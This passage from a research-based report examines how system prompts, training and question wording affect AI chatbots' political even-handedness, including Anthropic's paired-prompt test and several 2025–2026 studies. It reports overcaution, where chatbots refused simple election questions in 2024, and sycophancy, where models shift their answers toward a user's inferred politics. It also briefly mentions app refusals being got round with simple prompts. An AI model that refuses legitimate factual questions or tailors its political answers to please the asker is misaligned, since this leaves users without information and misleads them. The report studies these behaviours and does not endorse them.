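Claude's even-handedness comes from its training as well as its prompt. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on a list of written character traits, rewarding answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Others are in tension with the 2026 prompt. In one, Claude commits to not generating rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but the prompt has it write persuasive essays on request. In another, Claude considers it not its place to push people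 to challenge their perspectives, but the prompt has it end those essays with the other side's arguments. Anthropic called the process experimental and said it regularly revised the traits, so it may have resolved these tensions since.

### The paired-prompt test

The November 2025 post also introduced an automated test of even-handedness, which Anthropic has used in later releases. It works as follows:

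1. Anthropic chose 150 political topics and 9 types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story.
2. For each combination there is a pair of prompts from opposing political perspectives, which makes 150 × 9 = 1,350 pairs. In the voting-age example, one prompt might request an essay in favour of votes at 16 and the other an essay against.
3. The model under test answers each prompt separately, so it doesn't know that the other one exists.
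4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, reads the answers and grades them on three measures.

For the main measure, even-handedness, the grader checks whether the model engaged with both requests and whether the two answers are similar in depth and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

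| Model, November 2025 | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Grok 4 | xAI's | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude app's | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude app's | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's | 66% | 31% | 9% |

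Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. Llama 4 scored low, although Meta's suggested prompt tells the model not to refuse political requests. If Anthropic used that prompt, the instruction did not stop Llama 4 from refusing more often than the other five models. Even a model that agrees to every request can write better essays for one side.

Grok 4's high score shows how narrow the main measure is. Four months earlier, Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's views before giving an opinion. xAI had changed the prompt by November, but the test might have missed the behaviour even without that change, because most of its tasks call for an argument or an analysis and few call for the model's opinion. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when someone asks it to choose. Independent tests of political leaning in 2026 examined those choices.

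All these models are now old, and Claude's scores have since risen close to the maximum. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). If the October test used the same 1,350 pairs, each model failed only about 14. Scores this high are hardly useful for comparing models, and a further gain would mean little.

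### Why the scores do not isolate the prompt

The 2025 comparison can't isolate the effect of system prompts. Anthropic used prompts where they were publicly available, so it ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without them. The best and second-worst scores both came from models run without one. GPT-5's score of 89 percent is for the model developers reach through the API, and ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt, might have scored higher or lower.

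To measure a prompt's effect, a tester has to run the same model with and without it. Anthropic wrote in the 2025 post that the system prompt "can make a substantial difference to Claude’s responses", but gave no figure. Its summer 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, come closer to giving one.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports most safety tests both through the API with no system prompt and with a near-final version of the Claude app's prompt. The clearest results are for harmful requests, few of them political, where Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.34 percent of the time without the prompt and 98.54 percent with it. The prompt also slightly raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, from 0.09 to 0.47 percent.

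The card also covers the paired political prompts in both the API and the app, although Anthropic's discussion mainly compares each model with its predecessor. Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, and the improvement was larger without the system prompt, so the gap between the API and the app was smaller for Opus 5.

Besides adding a system prompt, the app always has Opus 5 reason before it answers (Anthropic calls this "thinking"), whereas the API results average runs with and without reasoning. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that Sonnet 5 and two earlier models were all more even-handed with reasoning switched on. Reasoning, rather than the system prompt, may therefore explain part of the gap between the API and the app.

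Claude Fable 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it always reasons in both set-ups. According to Anthropic's system card of September 2026, it scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The prompt could therefore raise its score by at most 1.7 points. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent Claude models. Anthropic's remark about a "substantial difference" may have been right for the models of 2025, but it cannot be true of Fable 5.1 on this measure unless the prompt lowers the score.

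The prompt probably has more effect on how often Claude mentions the other side, since it includes an explicit instruction to do so after persuasive writing. In the app, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8 percent of answers, against 59.5 percent for Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. These figures compare different models, so they can't confirm the prompt's role. The measure also has a weakness, because Anthropic wrote both the instruction and the test, and a model can raise its score by adding a routine paragraph that few readers want.

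The prompt had no clear effect on how the models handled election misuse. Anthropic ran 120 simulated conversations in which a user gradually pressed the model for help with things like cloning an official's voice or spreading fabricated election claims. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91 percent of them both with and without the prompt. Fable 5.1 did so in 90 percent without it and 88 percent with it, a difference well within the margin of error. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, by contrast, the app's set-up raised Opus 5's score from 69 to 90 percent.

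The likely reason is that Anthropic had added detailed instructions about self-harm to the prompt after finding specific faults in the model's answers. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has no passage on election misuse. A prompt seems to help most where it addresses a known fault, and a general commitment to fairness has less to correct in a model that already treats paired requests alike.

In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic encourages developers who use the API to copy its even-handedness instructions or write comparable ones, but doesn't require them to. In a footnote to the 2025 post, it notes that developers can configure Claude to reflect their own values and perspectives if they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

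### Objections to the test

Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and used its own model to grade the answers, so the results could be biased towards Claude. However, the grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it had two other models grade a sample of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's grades matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and those of Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

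These figures are less impressive than they sound because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, roughly the average score in the test, would still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 92 percent is clearly better than chance, but it leaves real disagreement about the pairs that matter, those that might fail.

Claude's and GPT-5's grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic staff looked at the answers, and an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, reports what they found. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Claude's standard seems better here, but Llama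 4's 66 percent depends partly on the choice of grader.

Outside checks are still limited. In April 2026 Anthropic was working with three organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. In October The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran its own 36 mirror-image pairs through Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A judge from outside Anthropic found the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't test it closely, because 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 percent.

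The prompts are also unlike most real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that it tested one short request at a time, concentrated on current US politics and gave every topic equal weight regardless of how much voters cared about it. Real users often mention their jobs, churches and grievances before asking a question. Timoneda's scripted users revealed their politics in a similar way, and Claude's willingness to take a position on abortion depended on those politics. A single-turn test that gives no background about the user could miss that pattern.

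The most serious problem is that a balanced pair of answers can be inaccurate. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the three measures tests for it. Two essays full of invented statistics could be rated even-handed if the statistics were equally impressive.

The test may even penalise accuracy. The grader checks whether the evidence is similarly strong on both sides, which is reasonable for the voting age, where people disagree largely about values, but less so for whether human activity is warming the climate. The evidence for one of the two climate essays is far better, and a model that reflects this could lose marks. The rule about giving each position's best case creates the same pressure in the app, although Claude can ease it by explaining at the end which factual claims are in dispute.

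Anthropic concedes in its post that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures "might show quite different results". It defends its criteria as a compromise, because nearly every model would fail a test with many more requirements, and a test that only compared the length of answers would miss loaded language.

### OpenAI's objectivity default

OpenAI's Model Spec says models should be objective by default, describing significant views fairly, particularly those with reliable evidence behind them. Unlike Claude's rule about persuasive writing, this ties the space a view receives to the evidence for it. But it gives the model more power, because the model has to judge which evidence is reliable. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders can't check which parts of this policy the prompt repeats.

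OpenAI published its own evaluation of political bias in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts, phrasing each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On the voting age, a user might ask in one version why selfish pensioners want to silence the young, and in another why the left wants to hand elections to children. One of OpenAI's models graded the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's slant.

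This design tests whether a loaded question shifts the answer towards the asker's view, which Anthropic's test largely leaves out. Loaded questions are closer to how people argue online, and a model could pass Anthropic's test but fail this one. But the evaluation shares two of the weaknesses of Anthropic's test. The company graded its own models, and the results are for whole models and don't show what the system prompt contributed.

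### Refusing election questions

A company can also stay neutral by having its chatbot refuse political questions. During the 2024 elections, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer many questions about candidates and voting and sent users to web search. Such refusals avoid favouring a party, but they also withhold simple facts, such as the date of an election. Outsiders could not tell whether a system prompt or a separate filter caused the refusals.

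Anthropic chose to answer such questions in 2026. For the US midterms, its app displayed a banner that sent people with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. The company also used more than 600 questions about the midterms to test whether Claude looked up current information. Anthropic reported in April that, with search available, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent.

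That is good practice for a model whose knowledge stops months before polling day. But chats with search turned on use unpublished versions of the prompt, so rules other than the published ones on even-handedness may also have shaped those answers.

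## Experiments on how far a system prompt moves political answers

Anthropic's scores suggest that a prompt asking for fairness adds little to a model that is already even-handed. Academic researchers have mostly asked how far a model's answers move when someone pushes it left or right. Their results range from a complete change of politics to almost no change, and much of the disagreement comes from how they ran their tests.

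### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model answers the voting-age question on a scale from 0 (firm support for votes at 16) to 10 (firm opposition). Four quantities describe how an instruction affects its answers.

- **Baseline:** the average answer without a political instruction. If n runs give the answers x₁ to xₙ, the baseline is b = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n.
- **Shift:** the distance from the baseline to the average answer under an instruction. If m_L and m_R are the averages under a left-wing and a right-wing instruction, the left shift is b − m_L and the right shift is m_R − b.
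- **Range:** the distance between the two steered averages, m_R − m_L.
- **Spread:** how much the answers vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. The usual measure is the standard deviation, s = √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)), where m is the average of those answers.

In an invented test, a researcher runs each version of the prompt five times.

| System prompt | Answers | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
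| No political instruction | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| "Answer as a left-wing adviser" | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| "Answer as a right-wing adviser" | 8, 7, 8, 9, 8 | 8 | 0.7 |

The left shift is 1, the right shift is 5 and the range is 6. The left shift is only slightly larger than the spread, so five runs are hardly enough to rule out chance. The right shift is far too large to be due to chance.

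The right-wing instruction moves this model five times as far as the left-wing one because the model started on the left. Both instructions bring it to within 2 points of the corresponding end of the scale, so the larger shift doesn't show that it obeys right-wing instructions more readily.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures steerability as the range between a model's answers under prompts that favour government power and its answers under prompts that favour individual rights. Gemma 3 27B had a wide range in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 was resistant to steering in some languages.

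### Political personas in the system prompt

The strongest evidence that a system prompt can control political answers comes from *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026). The study gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, system prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing a political persona. The twelve personas covered the economic left, the economic right, social libertarians and social authoritarians, each at three strengths. The models answered 70 political questions by choosing one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model answered the full set ten times with each persona and ten times without one as a baseline, for a total of 63,700 answers.

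The persona explained about 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent of either. These shares depend partly on the design, because personas chosen from opposite ends of politics will produce a lot of variation if models follow them at all. An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, attributed more than 90 percent of the variation to the model. However, the design did not guarantee that the models tested by Bućan and colleagues would follow the personas. They could have refused the roles or barely moved, but on a map with two 100-point axes, their average distance from the baseline ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2.

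Prompt length does not explain the movement. A politically neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek by about 4 points, compared with 38 for the extreme political personas.

Some of the movement comes from the models choosing the neutral label less often. They chose it 38 percent of the time without a persona and 2 percent of the time under the most extreme left-wing economic persona.

The personas also affected subjects they did not mention. In a follow-up test, the personas included positions on economics and government power but none on social tradition. Each model's social score still varied by 32 to 62 points between personas. A company's prompt about taxes could therefore change its chatbot's answers about marriage, at least if the prompt describes a persona.

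Stronger wording sometimes had a weaker effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. The models' safeguards may have limited the effect, or the extreme wording may have worked badly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The stronger pull of right-authoritarian cues

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues tested seven downloadable models with 200,000 synthetic personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. Each model took on each persona and responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. The researchers then added the words "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian"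 to the personas and repeated the test.

The figures below are average shifts for four of the models. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Model | Economic shift, right-authoritarian cue | Economic shift, left-libertarian cue | Social shift, right-authoritarian cue | Social shift, left-libertarian cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | −0.74 | +3.71 | −0.95 |
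| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | −1.02 | +7.18 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +2.83 | +1.36 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | −1.77 | +6.88 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian cue moved all seven models in the intended direction, usually further than the left-libertarian cue did. Three of the four small models moved to the economic right when given the left-libertarian cue. The word "libertarian" may explain this, since in American politics it is usually associated with support for free markets.

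Larger models generally responded more strongly to the labels. They also gave a wider variety of answers when given personas without an added label, covering 37 to 49 percent of the political map, compared with 14 to 35 percent for the small models. But the study compares only a few model families, and a developer may train its large and small models differently, so size may not be the cause.

Even roles that sound unpolitical affected the answers. Business-related personas tended to produce more right-wing economic answers, and history-related personas more left-wing ones. Some of the persona descriptions contained political hints, so the occupation alone may not explain the difference. Still, a company that tells its chatbot to act as an experienced business adviser might shift the chatbot's political answers without intending to.

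Bućan and colleagues also found larger shifts to the right. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. The researchers attribute this difference to the models' starting positions, since six of the seven started on the economic left and were already closer to the left-wing target. Despite the smaller shift, the left-wing persona brought models within 8 points of its target, while the right-wing persona left a gap of 11.

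The starting point explains less on the scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), where models began near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 points toward authority, about 89 percent of the available distance, while the libertarian persona moved them 29 points toward liberty, about 67 percent. Either models follow authoritarian instructions more fully, or the authoritarian personas were written more effectively.

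### Experiments in which models moved less

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that system prompts barely changed most models' answers to political questions. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising the arts. In one experiment, a short system prompt told the model to answer as someone with a left or right ideology. In another, the prompt also gave positions on nine subjects, including gun control and climate change. GPT-4.1 was among the models that barely changed their answers in either experiment. The main exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma2 model.

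The researchers counted how often "yes" was the more likely answer and also averaged the probability of "yes". The average probabilities moved much less than the counts, even for the GPT-5 models. The counts can exaggerate small changes, because a fall in probability from 51 to 49 percent registers as a complete reversal.

The researchers then put political examples in the user's message instead. Four other questions, with left-wing or right-wing answers, came before the test question. This produced much larger shifts, mainly on economic freedom, and adding more examples made the shifts larger still.

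But a further check casts doubt on many of these shifts. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models moved in the opposite political direction from the one intended, apparently because they were reacting more to the form of the questions than to the ideology in the examples. The GPT-5 models and Gemma2 passed this check. In a final experiment that mixed both forms of question, the GPT-5 models shifted in all six languages tested, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The evidence that examples work better than system prompts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that newer models respond more reliably.

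Stances also proved fairly stable in Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. They asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes in Asia and the Middle East, using five techniques:

- asking directly;
- adding a short argument against the model's original answer;
- adding arguments for both sides;
- reversing the question;
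- translating it into a language spoken in the countries concerned.

In 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept its stance through every change. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only 5 issues, and the much weaker Mistral 7B on 19. No technique changed any model's view that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. DeepSeek supported China's position on Tibet and the South China Sea throughout.

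This study does not directly measure the effect of a system prompt, because it changed only the user's message and never gave the model a political role. Some issues, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, also left little room for answers to change. Still, 98 of the 216 stances changed under at least one technique. For example, GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but answered that they were not the main motive when the message included a short counterargument.

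### The same information in the system prompt and the user's message

Neumann and colleagues gave models a description of the user, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and had them describe 50 groups. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to score how negative each group's description was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group, they took the difference between the most and least negative scores across all the types of user, then averaged these differences over the 50 groups. Moving the user description from the user's message to the system prompt raised this average by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but made practically no difference for GPT-4o mini.

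For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model accused centrists of helping to "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model said centrists lacked "courage and conviction". When users stated these identities in their own messages, the model gave both a mild description of centrists as people who take ideas from left and right.

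However, the researchers changed the wording as well as the position. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist". The system prompt told the model that it was talking to a socialist and should answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That extra instruction could explain much of the difference. A cleaner test would use the same wording in both places.

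Bianchi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since political text in the user's message changed their models' answers more. But they also changed the text, using a role or a list of positions in one place and answered questions in the other. Neither experiment shows how much placement alone matters.

### Why the baseline is not neutral

The effect of a system prompt is measured against a baseline, and a model's answers without a political instruction are not a neutral one. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the person asking said about themselves. Without an introduction, the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the question began "As a conservative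 Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. It rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the person asking identified as a progressive Democrat.

The smaller leftward shift is partly a ceiling effect, because a share that starts above 70 percent cannot rise by more than 30 points. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models chose the answer preferred by Democrats 75 percent of the time, nearly as often as when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat (87 percent). The models also tended to guess that the unidentified person was a researcher or pollster. On this view, even when a questionnaire has no introduction, the models already adapt their answers to the person they assume is asking.

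The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive, because a model asked what someone wants to hear may give the answer it would have chosen anyway. But the main result doesn't depend on those guesses. A sentence about the user was enough to reverse the apparent politics of all six models on the survey questions. An app that remembers a user's politics and passes them to the model could have a similar effect, even if the company's prompt contains no political instruction.

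The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions with the same substance but different political vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed the side the model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 4.2 percent for closed ones.

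Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs when the answers were multiple-choice, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. Although loaded words rarely made Haiku change sides, it still adapted when the researchers supplied the user's politics. Its answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, close to Luna's 0.68.

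This study also suggests that models don't always move more easily to the right. Compared with ordinary survey questions, wording that favoured the broadly liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points on average, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by only 0.23. However, loaded questions and political roles may affect answers differently, and studies of the two use different baselines.

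### Instructions to be neutral

Few experiments have tested the instruction to be neutral, which is the one companies would most readily defend in public. In the largest, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They compared two anonymous answers at a time. For 18 of the questions, participants saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning, Stanford GSB reports.

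The researchers then added a simple request for neutrality. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the models gave more ambivalent answers, which users saw as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

That is good evidence that a short instruction can change how people perceive a model's political answers, but weaker evidence that it made the answers fairer or more accurate. A more ambivalent answer may describe a real disagreement better, or it may avoid a question that has a clear answer. The researchers acknowledge that people can perceive an accurate statement as biased. Today's models may also have less for such an instruction to correct than the models of early 2025 did.

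A model's attempts at neutral text can also lean differently depending on the language. For *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages, some arguing for a position, some arguing against it and some meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to separate the arguments for and against, then checked where the neutral passages fell between them. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in that position as the choice of model. A company that tests its neutrality instruction only in English therefore can't assume that it will produce the same balance in Turkish or Greek. Alali and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini supported Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

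### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what they added to the prompt and how the models had to answer, so their main results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Added or changed text | Form of the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bućan and colleagues | A detailed political persona | Five levels of agreement | Average movement of 24 to 33 points on 100-point axes |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | An ideological label added to a persona | Four levels of agreement | Shifts of up to 7 points on 20-point axes |
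| Bianchi and colleagues | A short role or list of positions in the system prompt | Yes or no | Little change in most models |
| Alali and colleagues | Arguments, reversed questions and translations | Short answers sorted by another model | 98 of 216 stances changed at least once |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | A sentence about the person asking | Survey options | All six models crossed from the Democratic to the Republican side |
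| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Politically loaded words | Five options or up to 50 words of text | 16.9 or 4.2 percent of pairs changed sides |

A detailed persona specifies which answers the model should give, so large shifts are unsurprising. A loaded word or a brief counterargument leaves the answers much more open. But an explicit role doesn't always produce a large shift, and Bianchi and colleagues found only weak effects. Their short role descriptions had less content than the personas used by Bućan and colleagues, and most of their models were older or much smaller. The two studies agree better on newer models, since answers shifted for GPT-5 mini and nano in one and for GPT-5 in the other.

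Questionnaires can exaggerate an effect by forcing a model to choose when it would otherwise hedge, but open answers do not always move less. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded words had more effect on multiple-choice answers in nine of ten models, while questions built on a political assumption had more effect on open text in eight of ten. Longer tasks can be vulnerable too. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a single biased prompt reduced the neutrality of transcript summaries from 4.24 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, and a small and a large Llama model did about equally badly.

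How far a model's answers move also depends on the topic. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, gave nine models published arguments about 107 controversial issues. In 38.6 percent of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95 percent of the time before seeing any arguments. On some issues, one-sided arguments did not change the models' positions. Arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B more favourable to the ban.

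The same study found Grok 3 especially easy to persuade, whereas Alali and colleagues found Grok-3-mini the hardest to persuade of the models they tested. These are different models, and one study used published passages as arguments while the other used a sentence or less. A general claim that "Grok" is easy or hard to steer would be misleading.

### From role-play to deployed prompts

The role-play results apply most directly to products whose prompts assign a set of beliefs, such as Gab's Arya and xAI's conspiracy character. For ordinary assistants, they show what a company could probably achieve if it wanted a partisan chatbot. They are much weaker evidence of how a line such as "do not blindly trust the mainstream media" will affect an assistant's answers.

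In these experiments, the political persona was almost the whole system prompt. A deployed prompt may run to thousands of words, and an instruction about politics competes with others about accuracy, safety and balance. Users ask questions in their own words, often over several turns, and the model may search the web before it answers. These conditions could weaken or strengthen the effect of a political instruction. A rule about sources, for example, has little effect unless the chatbot can search.

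Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured where a fixed instruction can place a model, and that forced choices may overstate the movement. Bernardelle and colleagues likewise describe their ideological labels as extreme test cases. The models also become outdated quickly. The newest in these studies, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are smaller than their makers' leading models. Neither was tested with a political role in its system prompt.

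Experiments that edit a real prompt, such as Kröger and Barkett's rewrite of Grok 4's, give a better idea of what happens in a product than the role-play that most of these studies rely on. When Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the "mainstream narratives" line from another Grok prompt, most of the bias towards pro-life posts disappeared. This shows that a prompt can have a large effect without role-play.

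## Political behaviour that the system prompt does not explain

A system prompt can substantially change a model's political answers, but removing it does not make the model neutral. In 2026 several research teams tested models through the API, without the consumer apps' prompts, and still found political leanings. Another team tested the ChatGPT app and varied only whether it could use its memory of the user.

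### Picking candidates in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races. It used the API with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The two models agreed less than 10 percent of the time.

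Those percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, re-examined Convovo's public data, in which each model gave three answers for each of the 479 races in the main sample, or 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, or 75 percent of the total with refusals included. Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times, or 66 percent.

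The results are still very lopsided, but a model that found the Democrat only slightly better in every race would also choose the Democrat every time. The 97 percent figure therefore measures how consistently GPT preferred one party, not how strongly. GPT hardly adjusted to local opinion, choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and it was more likely to switch to the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims.

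The models also used different sources. Grok's results included X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok tended to search for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT tended to search for their positions on healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes did not look up the Republican. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for justification for a leaning they already had.

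To check this, Parikh switched search off for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in the other five races. Grok declined 27 times and chose three Democrats. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning in the trained model, while Grok's comes from its searches.

The first conclusion is well supported, since GPT kept its preference without any web pages to read. The second goes too far, because when a model refuses 27 times out of 30, the three remaining answers are too few to show whether it has lost its leaning. Convovo's later run of all 479 races has the same problem, since 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of them. That run also changed two things at once by removing search and supplying names and parties that the original question had left out.

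Grok's choice of sources may not be fixed either. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on that year's Senate races, and found that Grok relied on the New York Times. Grok may have turned to voter guides, which exist to recommend candidates, because it was required to give a single name.

Convovo added no system prompt, but every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called these potentially "hidden instructions". They may contain only descriptions of the search tool, but xAI has added its own text to API requests before.

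### What the apps declined to say

When Convovo asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps its question, both declined to choose. OpenAI told TechCrunch that ChatGPT is objective by default, that the study had explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to any headline about "ChatGPT's vote", but a weaker one to the finding about the model, because other firms can build the model into their own products.

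Parikh later got round the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched those from the API. If that result holds up, OpenAI and xAI have added something to their apps that controls whether the chatbot answers but leaves its political preference largely unchanged. Users who ask directly for a recommendation get none, but Parikh argues that the same preference might still shape answers about which issues matter most or which candidate has the better healthcare plan. His evidence on the apps is thin, because Bot Mutiny gives no count of their recommendations and a prompt that gets round a refusal may also affect which candidate the chatbot picks.

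An audit of ordinary accounts shows the same gap between advice and emphasis, on a much smaller scale. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the days just before the midterms. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), with no indication of which answers were personalised.

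ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. But with memory on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Personalised answers also differed from unpersonalised ones by 0.12 standard deviations more than unpersonalised answers differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

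These results are preliminary, and no single user would notice a shift this small. They matter here because the answers could change without OpenAI editing its political instructions. Convovo found that GPT chose Democrats for an anonymous questioner, whereas here ChatGPT with memory leaned slightly towards the user's own side.

### Whom a model answers, and what it tells them

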